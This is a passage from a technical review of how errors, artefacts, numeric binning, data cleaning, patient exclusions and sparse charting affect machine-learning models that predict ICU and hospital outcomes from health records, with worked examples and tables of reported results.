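Deasy and colleagues use blood pH as their main example of how bins deal with artefacts. They report that the pipeline discarded several tens of thousands of physiologically impossible readings caused by equipment faults, and they give a blood pH below 7 as an example of an impossible value.

A blood pH of 5.5, which they attribute to faulty machines, is incompatible with life, but patients can survive a pH of 6.9. The normal range in arterial blood is 7.35 to 7.45, and doctors grade diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, as severe when the pH falls below 7.0. Most of these patients recover with treatment. Values below 7 also occur during and shortly after a cardiac arrest. In an ICU such a result can be one of the most urgent in the record, and a plausibility range with a lower limit of 7 would delete it. The readings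 of 5.5 may instead be urine results stored under the same label as blood results. Urine commonly has a pH of 5 to 8, and laboratories often report it in steps of 0.5, so a shared label would also produce a cluster at 5.5.

Nor does the pipeline really discard these readings. It puts them in the lowest bin, together with the lowest genuine values, and how well that works depends on how common the errors are. The eICU error rates that O'Halloran and colleagues found show the problem:

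- Very rare errors do little harm. About one heart rate in 2,300 was implausible in MIMIC-III, too few to change the meaning of a bin that holds a tenth of the readings.
- Errors in a few percent of readings are the worst case. In the eICU monitor data, 3.1 percent of temperatures were probable errors, mostly Fahrenheit values among Celsius ones. These would make up almost a third of the top bin, so a patient with a fever of 40 °C would share a token with people whose temperature was normal.
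- Very common errors may fill a bin of their own. Of the central venous pressures, 15.1 percent were probable errors. If nearly all of them were too high, they would occupy the whole top bin, and the model could learn to ignore it.

Deasy and colleagues argue that a model can learn to disregard a bin of random artefacts. This holds if the bin contains little else. If the bin also contains real extreme values, the model learns an average of the two groups, which understates the danger for the patients whose values are real. Using more bins separates the groups better but leaves the model fewer examples to learn from in each bin.

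Albu and colleagues recommend the more common approach, in which a program deletes values outside a plausible range or marks them as missing. They also point out that the number of gross errors depends on the software, since some record systems reject a temperature above 45 °C and others accept any number. The contents of the outermost bins will therefore differ between hospitals even if their patients are alike.

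### Whole records from two hospitals

In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, introduced the idea of turning an entire record into tokens. They used 216,221 adult hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, and University of Chicago Medicine. For predictions at discharge, the records came to 46.9 billion tokens, including every word of the doctors' notes from Chicago.

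The researchers stored the records in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging medical data. FHIR defines containers, such as "observation" or "medication order", but lets each hospital keep its own codes inside them. The researchers therefore did not have to match one hospital's drug codes to the other's. They trained a separate set of models for each hospital, which learned that hospital's codes from scratch.

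These are the AUROCs for the two hospitals, compared with simpler regression models that use a small number of chosen variables:

| Outcome and time of prediction | Whole record | Chosen variables |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, 24 hours after admission | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days, at discharge | 0.77 and 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
| Stay of at least 7 days, 24 hours after admission | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.74 |

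At a threshold that caught 80 percent of deaths, doctors at the San Francisco hospital would have had to examine 7.4 patients for each true case, compared with 14.3 using the simpler model. As in the study by Deasy and colleagues, the models being compared differed in several ways. The better-performing one averaged the predictions of three types of neural network, which the team tuned with more than 201,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

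According to the supplement to the preprint *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018), the software normalised numbers in the "raw" records and sorted them into buckets whose size an automatic search had chosen. It dropped rare words from the notes and translated diagnoses and procedures into standard categories where a hospital had not done so. One of the three networks usually averaged everything within 12-hour steps. The researchers also left out cancelled stays, stays under 24 hours and purely administrative ones, which made up less than 1 percent of the total.

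The regression model for death needed one more correction. Some temperatures were in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit, so the researchers wrote a rule that treated any value below 90 as Celsius and converted it to Fahrenheit. They used hand-made variables like this only in the simpler models. A network with fine enough buckets can do without the rule, because 37 and 98.6 fall into different buckets and the network can learn to treat both as normal. A consistent unit mix-up is therefore one of the easier errors to learn around, provided it was as common in the training data as it is in use.

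The researchers handled timestamps more carefully than many later studies did. Bedside measurements had both a recorded time and an entry time, which could be later. Models that used the recorded time were significantly more accurate, but the researchers chose the entry time because a live model could not have had the value any earlier. The difference in accuracy shows how much a careless choice of timestamp can inflate results on stored data. Their study was also retrospective, so they did not run the models on a live feed.

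### The Berlin heart-surgery models

Two studies from the German Heart Center Berlin used the table design, with fixed time steps and chosen measurements. Meyer, Zverinski and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning for real-time prediction of complications in critical care*, trained recurrent networks on data from the first 24 hours after heart surgery to predict death, kidney failure and bleeding that required another operation, including cases that occurred after those 24 hours. They wrote that the method used routine data "without the need for any manual processing" and argued that correcting records by hand would rule out real-time use.

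The team still made choices about the data. The model used 52 measurements, each of which staff had documented for at least half of the patients. It received one row every 30 minutes, and a program filled gaps by repeating the last value until a new one arrived (forward filling). The team also left out drug prescriptions and orders for blood transfusions, so that the model would learn from the patient's condition and not from the staff's reactions to it. Deasy and colleagues, by contrast, kept everything.

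Forward filling repeats an error until the next measurement. Suppose a damaged blood sample gives a falsely high potassium at 06:00 and the next test is at 18:00. In a table with 30-minute steps, the false value fills 24 consecutive rows, but in Deasy and colleagues' design it appears as one token in one hour. The difference hardly matters for a heart rate that the monitor updates every minute.

The Berlin networks reached AUROCs of 0.95 for death, 0.96 for kidney failure and 0.87 for bleeding, compared with 0.71, 0.72 and 0.58 for standard clinical rules that the researchers had adapted to the task. The test sets contained as many patients with the complication as without it, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be on the ward but does not affect the AUROC. In the test set, 90 percent of the patients predicted to die did die. Among all heart-surgery patients in the database,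 6.2 percent died. At that death rate, with the same sensitivity (0.85) and specificity (0.91), about 38 percent of the patients predicted to die would do so.

Meyer and colleagues also tested the method on 5,898 heart-surgery patients from MIMIC-III, with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.91 and 0.75. They added safeguards against overfitting for this smaller dataset, which suggests they retrained the networks. If so, the result supports the method at a second hospital but doesn't show that the Berlin model itself would work there.

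In *Deep-learning-based real-time prediction of acute kidney injury outperforms human predictive performance* (Rank, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2020), a network estimated every 15 minutes whether a patient would develop moderate or severe kidney injury within seven days of surgery. The hospital's data had a resolution of up to one minute, but the network received 96 measurements in 15-minute steps. A program filled gaps by repeating the patient's last value (forward filling). If there was no earlier value, it inserted a default that a clinical expert had set for all patients. The network receives this default in the same form as a real measurement, so the input doesn't show that nobody ordered the test.

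The program scaled each variable by subtracting its median and dividing by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. Outliers barely affect these two figures, unlike the mean and standard deviation, so ordinary patients remain distinguishable, but the outliers themselves remain enormous. With the heart-rate quartiles that Deasy and colleagues report, 84 beats per minute becomes −0.04 and 9,999,999 becomes about 400,000. Percentile bins would instead turn each value into one of ten tokens.

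Urine records were harder to handle, because low urine output is part of the definition of kidney injury. Staff on normal wards sometimes documented urine incompletely, and the missing entries could be mistaken for kidney injury. Rank and colleagues therefore used urine values only from the operating theatre, the recovery room and the ICU. A program can apply the same rule to live data, but someone who knew the wards had to devise it.

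The researchers made some of their corrections by hand. After reading the doctors' notes, they removed 28 of the 392 patients set aside for testing, mainly because of a wrongly recorded time of surgery, a poorly documented operation or existing kidney failure that the automatic filter had missed. They did not check the training set this way. If it had the same share of such cases, about 160 of its 2,224 admissions were faulty, and the network learned in spite of them. On the ward, nobody would remove these patients, so the test set was somewhat cleaner than live data.

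The network's AUROC was 0.89 on 350 test patients drawn at random from the remaining 364, and 0.85 on 1,945 patients with a more realistic 10 percent rate of kidney injury. In a direct comparison at one moment per patient, the network scored 0.90 and seven experienced doctors scored 0.75. The doctors saw the data at the original resolution but could not examine the patients. We can learn a good deal from this comparison about the value of automatic prediction, but little about the effect of errors, because the doctors worked from the same uncorrected chart.

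### Models pretrained on event sequences

Since 2025, many researchers have used event tokens to build general models, often called foundation models. During pretraining, the model predicts the next event in a patient's record, so it can learn from every record without labelled outcomes. Researchers then use the pretrained model for many different predictions.

The largest of these come from Epic, an American company that makes EHR software. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) presents the first Curiosity models. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (2026) presents the latest, which also predicts death and extends the clinical predictions to children. Epic's database covers more than 300 million patients. To estimate the risk of an event, the model generates many possible continuations of a patient's record, and the predicted risk is the share that contain the event. If 12 of 100 continuations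 end in death, the risk is 12 percent. The database is not quite raw, because Epic has removed duplicate records and identifying details.

Percentile bins are still the most common way to encode numbers:

- *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) sorts laboratory values, vital signs and drug doses into ten bins whose limits come only from the training data, and it needs just 1,385 tokens in total.
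- *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) also uses ten bins but calculates them separately for MIMIC-IV, eICU and INSPIRE, a database of surgical patients. The bins adapt to each source's errors, and the same blood pressure may get a different token in each.

Some models keep the number itself. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, encode each event's type, value, unit and time, without converting the data to regular time steps. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a model that receives scaled numbers after "minor data cleaning", in which a program drops rarely used codes and forward-fills vital signs over short gaps. A third approach writes the record out as text for an ordinary language model. In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025), the only compulsory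 steps are replacing codes with descriptions and removing duplicates, and values appear in brackets with their units. A temperature wrongly recorded as "98.6 Celsius" would reach the model unchanged. A language model might recognise the mistake from its general knowledge, but the study does not show this.

None of these encodings detects an error. Researchers who deal with errors explicitly apply fixed rules before the data reach the model. For a model that predicts bowel cancer from British primary-care records, *How Deep is the Signal?* (2026) converts units to a common standard, after which 96 percent of the numerical values remain. It represents missing values with a learned vector. If a code occurs several times on one day, the program keeps one event with the median value, which shortened the records by 25 percent. With three or more readings, the median also removes a single extreme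 value. For waveforms, *A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (2026) describes a model that accepts whichever signals a patient has, so no program has to generate the missing ones.

### Does it matter how a model encodes numbers?

Binning throws away detail. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, give the example of potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 mEq/L. Both are too high, but 7.0 is far more dangerous for the heart. With ten bins, the two probably share a token. To test whether this harms predictions, they trained 156 models on MIMIC-IV with different encodings. Each model received the first 24 hours of a hospital stay, and a simple regression on its internal state then predicted outcomes in the following 24 hours.

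The table lists changes relative to a common design that uses one token for the measurement and another for the decile of its value. Each range covers the four groups of outcomes of one type. The rank correlation measures how closely the order of the predicted values matches the order of the actual values, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Encoding | Change in AUROC, yes-or-no outcomes | Change in rank correlation, numerical outcomes |
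|---|---|---|
| Measurement and bin in one token | +0.002 to +0.033 | +0.032 to +0.114 |
| 100 bins instead of 10 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Blend of two neighbouring bins | −0.002 to 0.000 | −0.011 to +0.003 |
| Scaled number instead of bins | −0.057 to −0.050 | −0.162 to −0.065 |

Finer bins did not help, and scaled numbers did clearly worse. The scaled version also limited outliers, by cutting off values at five units from the median. With the MIMIC-III heart-rate quartiles, that cutoff would treat all rates above about 178 beats per minute alike, which preserves more detail than a top bin does. Lee and colleagues could not explain why scaling did worse. The result may be specific to this way of scaling, but it suggests that models can be made robust to outliers with little loss of accuracy on average. The averages are less reassuring for rare extremes, since dangerously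 high potassium was the one outcome that models predicted less well with combined tokens, by 0.023 in AUROC.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, found the same advantage for combined tokens on 73 of 74 prediction tasks at a children's hospital in Toronto. With separate tokens, "third bin" means something different after "glucose" than after "sodium", and the model has to learn each pairing from limited data. Deasy and colleagues had already used combined tokens in 2020.

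Lee and colleagues also compared the original MIMIC-IV events with a version in which clinicians had chosen the relevant events, merged duplicate codes and standardised units. The vocabulary shrank from 17,752 tokens to 397. Predictions improved for four of eight groups of outcomes and worsened for two. The largest declines included predictions of the start of dialysis, low blood sugar and the lowest potassium value, so the selection may have removed entries that were useful for predicting kidney and metabolic outcomes. Because the choice of events, the codes and the units changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from correcting errors.

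Artefacts can affect the outcomes in such studies as well as the inputs. Some of the models had to predict a patient's highest and lowest heart rate over the next 24 hours. If the stored record has a false zero in that period and no filter removes it, the zero becomes the "correct" lowest heart rate.

Timing errors are a further weakness, because a sequence model depends on the order of events and binning cannot correct that order. Guo and colleagues placed each laboratory test at the time of the final result, and in some models they added the test request and the sample collection as separate events. MIMIC does not record these stages separately, so they could not test this approach on it. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* places laboratory values at the time of measurement. If that means the time of the blood draw, the model receives results before any doctor could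 have had them. Guo, Lee and their colleagues tested their models only on stored records, where such a mistake raises the score instead of causing a visible failure.

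## Does cleaning the data first make a model better?

The models in the previous section differed from their competitors in several ways at once, so their results do not show what cleaning contributes. To test cleaning directly, researchers train the same kind of model on cleaned and uncleaned copies of the same records and compare the errors. "Better" can mean different things here. The model may score higher on test patients whose data were cleaned the same way. It may predict more accurately for all patients arriving on a ward, including those whose records researchers would have discarded. Or it may be safer, because a bad reading is less likely to cause a badly wrong prediction.

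Cleaning the data can raise a model's test score without improving its predictions. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 percent of 800 patients with complete records, but only 70 percent of 200 patients with gaps in their records, for an overall accuracy of 86 percent. If researchers remove those 200 patients from the test data, accuracy rises to 90 percent, but the model's predictions are the same and the ward will still admit patients with incomplete records.

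### Eleven filters, one at a time

Subedar and colleagues tested filters mainly on about 46,000 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. For each admission, they built a table of seven vital signs over the first 24 hours, with one cell per vital sign per hour (168 cells). They applied each filter separately to the unfiltered data.

| Filter | What it does |
|---|---|
| Seven value filters, one per vital sign | Delete single readings outside a range: heart rate 1–600 beats per minute, breathing rate 1–70 per minute, temperature 21–50 °C, oxygen saturation 1–100%, systolic pressure 1–400 mmHg, diastolic and mean pressure 1–300 mmHg |
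| Gap filling | Fills an empty hour from the three nearest hours that have a value |
| Long missing segment | Drops the patient if any one vital sign is missing or 0 for at least 10 hours in a row |
| Long gap | Drops the patient if all seven vital signs are missing or 0 for at least 2 hours in a row |
| High invalid data | Drops the patient if at least 10% of the 168 cells are missing or 0 |

They also tested the seven value filters together.

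The researchers set wide value ranges to keep extreme but real readings, such as the heart rates of up to 500 beats per minute that can occur in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. But the ranges also let through false readings, such as a pressure of 290 mmHg from a flushed arterial line or a temperature of 32 °C from a slipped probe. The experiment therefore tests the effect of removing impossible values, but not of removing plausible values that are wrong.

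Gap filling gives nearer hours more weight. If the heart rate was 80 in hour 3, 90 in hour 5 and 120 in hour 8, the estimate for hour 4 is (80 + 90 + 120/4) / (1 + 1 + 1/4), or about 89. Two of the three values come from later hours. That is acceptable for a single prediction made after 24 hours, but a model that updates its prediction every hour could not fill gaps this way.

Subedar and colleagues then trained random forests of 300 trees to predict death in hospital and a total ICU stay of more than three days. In each round they trained on 70 percent of the patients, chose the decision threshold on 10 percent and tested on the remaining 20 percent, until every patient had been in a test group once. They repeated this four times, dividing the patients differently each time.

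They scored the models by accuracy and macro F1. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Macro F1 averages the F1 for deaths and the F1 for survivals, so the roughly 10 percent of patients who died count as much as the 90 percent who survived. A model that predicts survival for everyone has an accuracy of 90 percent but a macro F1 of only 0.47.

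Subedar and colleagues compared each filtered model with the unfiltered baseline using McNemar's test, which counts only the patients whom one model classified correctly and the other wrongly. If a filter corrects 1,200 predictions and makes 1,000 others wrong, the test statistic is (1,200 − 1,000)² / (1,200 + 1,000), or 18.2, and the p-value is about 0.00002. They suggest that a p-value below 0.0001 means the filter has fundamentally changed the problem. That claim is too strong, because in a dataset of 46,000 patients a net gain of 200 correct predictions raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The test can also miss a large change. If a filter corrected 3,000 predictions and made 3,000 others wrong, the statistic would be zero.

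### What removing impossible values did

The paper shows the effect sizes in bar charts and describes them in words. Applying all seven value filters made predictions of long stays slightly less accurate, while several filters consistently raised both accuracy and macro F1 for predictions of mortality. The researchers attribute this difference to how the impossible values were distributed among patients. If these values are more common in patients with the outcome, they help the model tell the groups apart, so removing them makes the task look harder. Removing them helps when they are spread in a misleading way.

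Large effects were unlikely, because the heart rate filter removed only about one reading in 2,300 and random forests tolerate outliers.

The researchers further reduced the difference between the filtered and unfiltered data by replacing every cell that was still empty with 0 before training. If the only heart rate in an hour was a false 0, the filter deleted it and the program then put a 0 back. If the only oxygen saturation in an hour was an impossible 150 percent, the model received 150 without the filter and 0 with it. The filter improved the hourly average only in hours with several readings.

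Subedar and colleagues tested only random forests, so the small effects they found do not carry over to logistic regression or neural networks. In those models, a single extreme heart rate can distort the scaling of all the other heart rates.

### What dropping patients with gaps did

The three filters that drop whole patients had much larger effects, because they change who is in the dataset. The 10 percent rule allows up to 16 empty cells per patient. If nurses take a patient's temperature every four hours, 18 of the 24 temperature cells are empty, so the rule deletes that patient even if the other six vital signs are complete.

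The filters also remove patients who die or leave the ICU early. The inclusion rules do not require a 24-hour stay. A patient who dies ten hours after admission has no readings for the other 14, so all three filters delete her. Without a filter, she enters the model with 98 zeros, which a decision tree can use to detect that monitoring stopped. Deleting such patients removes easy cases from the long-stay task, because patients who leave the ICU on the first day, dead or alive, rarely have a total stay of more than three days.

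It is unclear whether cleaning the data improves or worsens mortality prediction, because Subedar and colleagues describe the same chart in two incompatible ways. In one passage, and again in their discussion, they write that the filters that drop patients strongly harmed mortality prediction. They argue that staff often monitor the sickest patients intermittently, because of transfers, scans and procedures, so removing these patients blurs the difference between those who die and those who survive. In another passage, they write that the high-invalid-data filter slightly raised accuracy and clearly raised macro F1, because it moved the two groups further apart.

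They support the second account with average vital signs. After the filter, the averages for heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation rose among patients who died and fell among survivors. Whether this moves the two groups further apart depends on their averages before the filter. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* by Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017) gives baseline figures for MIMIC-III. The median heart rate was 90 in patients who died and 84 in survivors, but the median of the mean blood pressure was 74 mmHg in patients who died and 77 mmHg in survivors. The reported shift would therefore widen the gap in heart rate and narrow the gap in blood pressure.

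The heart rate averages are also sensitive to outliers. The researchers applied each filter to the unfiltered data, which still included the patient with an average heart rate of 555,652. He alone raised the average of all 46,000 admissions by about 12 beats per minute, so a filter that happened to drop him would shift his group's average even if it did nothing else.

A change in the death rate could also explain a higher macro F1. Suppose a model detects 75 percent of deaths and correctly classifies 80 percent of survivors. If 10 percent of the patients die, its macro F1 is 0.65. If the filter leaves a group in which 15 percent die, the same model has a macro F1 of 0.69, while its accuracy stays at about 79 percent.

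It also matters whether the deleted patients were still in the test set. The researchers write that they scored all versions on the same patients. If those included the deleted patients, a higher score would be a real gain, because a model trained on complete records would also predict better for patients with gaps. But then the filter could not have made the test easier, which the researchers say it did. The experiment is good evidence that dropping patients can change the results substantially, but it doesn't establish whether the practice helps or harms patients with incomplete records.

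### Raw and processed inputs

Purushotham and colleagues compared processed and raw inputs for a wider range of models. They used data from the first 24 hours after ICU admission to predict death in hospital for 35,627 adults in MIMIC-III, and prepared three versions:

- The processed version contained the 17 variables of the SAPS II severity score. The researchers removed outliers using medical knowledge and combined related measurements, for example by adding up the three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale.
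- The raw version contained the same information as 20 separate variables. The researchers deleted negative values but kept all other outliers.
- The large raw version had 135 variables, including drugs, fluids and many more laboratory tests.

Even the raw versions had gone through some automatic cleaning. If at least 90 percent of a variable's records used the same unit, a program kept those and deleted the rest, so a ward that used a rarer unit would lose all its values for that variable. If fewer did, the program converted the units, or dropped the variable if no conversion rule existed. It also combined simultaneous readings and filled gaps using earlier and later values.

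The table shows the AUROCs. The Super Learner is a weighted combination of many standard algorithms, including the four listed above it. The deep network combines a recurrent part for the hourly measurements with a simpler part for fixed facts such as age.

| Model | Processed, 17 variables | Raw, 20 variables | Raw, 135 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
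| Random forest | 0.798 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Boosted trees | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.863 |
| Small neural network | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.757 |
| Super Learner | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.866 |
| Deep network | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.941 |

All the standard algorithms did worse on the 20 raw variables than on the 17 processed ones. The random forest lost the most, 0.040, although it should be among the least sensitive to outliers. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from the lack of combined variables, since a tree needs many splits to reconstruct the sum of three coma scores.

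The deep network gained 0.007, about as much as its score varied between test rounds. Purushotham and colleagues conclude that deep learning models do not need rule-based preprocessing. Their results support this for the AUROC of one network, on data from one hospital, with the same faults in training and testing. The support is weaker for rare outcomes. For death within three days, which affected about 1.5 percent of patients, the researchers also measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This score falls when many of the patients with the highest predicted risks are false alarms, and its chance level equals the share of patients with the outcome. It dropped from 0.284 on the processed data to 0.186 on the raw data. For death within two days, it barely changed (0.253 and 0.248). With so few deaths the scores are unstable, but the larger drop shows that an almost unchanged AUROC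 for one outcome does not guarantee an equally stable score for another.

The deep network's jump to 0.941 with 135 variables comes from extra information such as drug doses, and is about ten times as large as the difference between processed and raw inputs. The Super Learner gained only 0.023 from the extra variables, which brought it back to its score on the processed data. The comparison is uneven, though, because the deep network received hourly values while the standard algorithms received only summaries of each measurement over time.

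### Patients who never enter the dataset

Researchers usually exclude many patients before they clean any values. Subedar and colleagues used about 46,000 admissions from MIMIC-III. Purushotham and colleagues began with 38,425 first admissions of adults and kept 35,627 after excluding early deaths. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), which also covers mortality and long stays in MIMIC-III, includes only first ICU stays of at least 36 hours, a total of 21,877.

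Excluding patients is harmless if staff can apply the same rule at the moment of prediction. Suppose a model makes its prediction 24 hours into an ICU stay. Leaving out patients who have already died or gone home is harmless, because staff know who they are and nobody needs a prediction for them. But a rule that excludes stays shorter than 36 hours also removes patients who die or leave in the next 12 hours. Staff can't identify those patients at 24 hours, so the model would have to assess them on the ward.

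Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) write in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* that researchers often choose their tasks and preprocessing separately for each publication, which makes results hard to compare. On ICU benchmarks, the choice of dataset, patient group and preprocessing often affects the score more than the type of model does. But Subedar and colleagues found that their own pipeline and MIMIC-Extract, a widely used program for preparing MIMIC-III data, led to similar performance in their standard settings.

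A stronger test is to train a model on patients selected by one rule and apply it to patients selected by another. Omnicuris (2026), a medical website, summarises a COVID-19 study that did this. The models became noticeably less accurate when the inclusion rules changed, and some rules affected certain demographic groups more than others. This second-hand account deserves less weight than the other evidence here, but the result is what one would expect if the rules change the mix of patients.

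Researchers can at least show the effect of their exclusions. The software package in *Equiflow* draws a flow diagram of how many patients each step removes and how the make-up of the remaining group changes. Subedar and colleagues' toolbox does something similar for filters by comparing average vital signs before and after each one. These averages don't show the effect of gap filling, however, because they leave out empty cells and the filled-in values are close to the patient's own average.

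### Correcting the outcomes

Errors also occur in the outcome labels, the record of which patients had the event. A model trained on wrong labels learns incorrect associations even if every measurement is correct.

*Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct labels automatically, using a small set of cases with carefully checked labels. For each doubtful case, the program calculates how well each possible label fits, compared with the checked cases. Suppose 4 of the 99 checked cases fit their own labels no better than the doubtful patient fits "not admitted to the ICU". The score for that label is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05. If "admitted" scores 0.70, the difference is 0.65. The program changes the label if the difference exceeds a threshold, for which the researchers tried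 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If every label scores below 0.1, it deletes the case as an outlier.

The researchers tested the method on articles about liver injury, data on breast cancer subtypes, and data on 2,113 COVID-19 patients, 60 of whom went to the ICU. They scrambled up to 80 percent of the training labels. For the COVID-19 patients, cleaning improved the AUROC in all 48 tests with scrambled labels, and the largest gain was from 0.597 to 0.739. When the labels were not scrambled, cleaning did not significantly improve results for the articles or the breast cancer subtypes, but it helped some of the COVID-19 models, perhaps because some of the artificial ICU cases the researchers had added to balance the two groups were misleading.

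Cleaning can also add errors. When more than half of the article labels were wrong and the threshold was 0.5 or 0.2, the program sometimes left more wrong labels than there were before cleaning. Randomly scrambled labels are also an easier test than real hospital records, where errors follow patterns. Clerks may repeatedly miscode the same diagnosis, and a program can treat a consistent error as correct, especially if the checked cases contain it too. Deleting outliers carries the same risk as dropping patients with gaps in their data, since an outlier may be a real patient with a rare condition.

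For some outcomes there is no label to correct. Kendall, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of physiological shock in intensive care units*, wanted to detect hidden bleeding in 33,924 ICU stays at the Mayo Clinic, but the records did not state who had bled. They assumed that patients who received at least three transfusions of red blood cells within 12 hours had almost certainly bled, and left the model to infer when they bled and who else had bled. They also checked the model on a small group of patients whose records clinicians had reviewed. The transfusion rule finds bleeding that staff recognised and treated. It misses patients who bled to death before a third transfusion and those whose bleeding nobody noticed, although the model is meant to help such patients.

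### Should a model train only on plausible values?

Subedar and colleagues argue that cleaning should make a model better, even if its test score falls slightly. They think that a model in clinical use should never base a prediction on a physiologically impossible value, and that doctors need to be able to understand its reasons. It doesn't help a doctor much to be told that a patient is at risk because his oxygen saturation is 150 percent. An impossible value may still predict the outcome, for instance if one ward has both a faulty sensor and the sickest patients. But once the sensor is replaced, that connection disappears and the model becomes less accurate for reasons unrelated to any patient.

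One argument against cleaning is that sensors on the ward will keep producing impossible values, and a model trained without them may react unpredictably. Cleaning rules can also delete real readings from emergencies, such as a blood pH of 6.9. Errors can be informative too, because staff disconnect sensors during resuscitation. Removing outliers did not improve the AUROC of Purushotham and colleagues' deep network.

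Much of this disagreement disappears if the same program checks the values in training and in live use, as Albu and colleagues advise, because the model then never receives an impossible reading. The program can mark an impossible value as deleted instead of replacing it with 0, which keeps the information that something went wrong. The limits should be wide enough to let real extremes through. But filtering does not remove plausible wrong values, such as the pressures from a half-clotted line, and the model will still receive those in live use.

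A hospital cannot filter out patients in the same way. If researchers drop everyone with more than a few gaps from the training data, the ward must either use the model on patients unlike those it learned from or withhold its predictions for them. Valeriano (2025) removes cases that are unusually hard to classify from the training data and, in use, rejects predictions with low confidence. On three healthcare datasets, this made the remaining predictions more reliable, and the model still gave predictions for a large proportion of cases. The hospital can see which patients were rejected, whereas patients whom researchers deleted before the test appear in no error rate. If a hospital used the 10 percent rule to reject predictions, patients would go without one merely because nurses took their temperature every four hours.

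None of these experiments measured whether cleaning makes a model safer. Accuracy, F1 and AUROC summarise results over thousands of patients, most of whom have no gross error in their data. If bad readings ruined the predictions for 100 of 46,000 patients, accuracy would fall by about 0.2 percentage points at most, which is less than many of the differences that researchers treat as noise. Those 100 patients may be the ones for whom cleaning matters most, so researchers testing safety have to examine them separately, or insert errors into the data and measure how much the predictions change.

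## How often do vital signs need to be recorded?

Bedside monitors update vital signs about once a second, but most hospital records hold far fewer values, so even a record without errors can leave out most of what happened to the patient. In *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration*, for example, nurses mostly charted vital signs every one to four hours.

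Sparse recording can harm a prediction model by missing short events between readings, introducing errors into the outcome labels that researchers derive from the record, and leaving out trends in the inputs that could have given a warning. These problems can occur separately. For example, a hospital could label events from second-by-second data but still give its model only hourly inputs.

### Short events fall between readings

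If staff take readings at a fixed interval and an event begins at a random moment, the chance that at least one reading catches it is the event's length divided by the interval, up to a maximum of 1. Readings every 15 minutes have a 20 percent chance of catching a three-minute drop in blood pressure, and readings every 5 minutes have a 60 percent chance. Both schedules will always catch a drop that lasts 20 minutes.

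The right interval between measurements therefore depends on how long the events last. *Postprandial Hypotension in Clinical Geriatric Patients and Healthy Elderly* examined 20 patients on a geriatric ward whose blood pressure fell after meals. The low pressure lasted 14 to 108 minutes in 15 of them and 2 to 8 minutes in the other five. Measuring every 6 minutes would have missed at least two of the patients, and measuring every 15 minutes would have missed four.

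During surgery, staff usually measure blood pressure often enough to miss little. Wijnberge, van der Ster and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Intermittent versus Continuous Non-Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring*, compared an ordinary arm cuff, which mostly took a reading every two to five minutes, with a finger cuff that measured continuously. They counted an event whenever the mean pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for more than a minute. The arm cuff missed 80 of 1,006 events (8 percent) and detected the others a median of 1.2 minutes late. The missed events were mild, with a typical lowest pressure of about 60 mmHg.

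Charting in an emergency department is much sparser. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022) compared nurses' charts with minute-by-minute monitor data from 25,751 visits to a Californian hospital. Nurses charted a median of four sets of vital signs per visit, and the median visit lasted more than five hours. The charts recorded only 25.7 percent of new cases of low blood pressure, 16.5 percent of new fast heart rates and 13.3 percent of new low oxygen saturations. In the cases they did record, low blood pressure appeared in the chart a median of 15 minutes after the monitor first showed it, and low oxygen saturation a median of 67 minutes after.

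These figures probably overstate the clinical loss. A single minute at 101 beats per minute or 94 percent oxygen saturation counted as an abnormality, and a loose finger clip can easily produce a reading of 94 percent. Kim and Jin also simulated a rule under which nurses take the next readings after 80 minutes if the vital signs have barely changed since the previous set, and after 40 minutes if any of them has changed more. With about the same number of readings, the rule caught 39 percent more cases of low blood pressure and more than twice as many cases of low oxygen.

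### Counting the same events at seven intervals

Shah, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *EHR Sampling Interval Bias Detection and Burden of Blood Pressure Excursions*, studied 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body and can take over some of the heart's work. Arterial lines provided each child's mean blood pressure every 5 seconds. The researchers took medians of these readings over longer intervals and compared them with the pressures nurses had charted, typically every half hour.

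A low-pressure event was a three-minute window in which every available value lay below the 10th percentile for the child's age. In a high-pressure event, every available value lay above the 90th percentile. The burden is the average amount, in mmHg, by which a child's pressure was beyond the limit over the whole recording, summed here over all 78 children.

| Interval | Number of values | Low-pressure events | Low-pressure burden | High-pressure events | High-pressure burden |
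|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 11,432,379 | 13,936 | 36.7 | 1,525 | 18.7 |
| 30 seconds | 1,907,360 | 16,127 | 36.5 | 2,005 | 18.2 |
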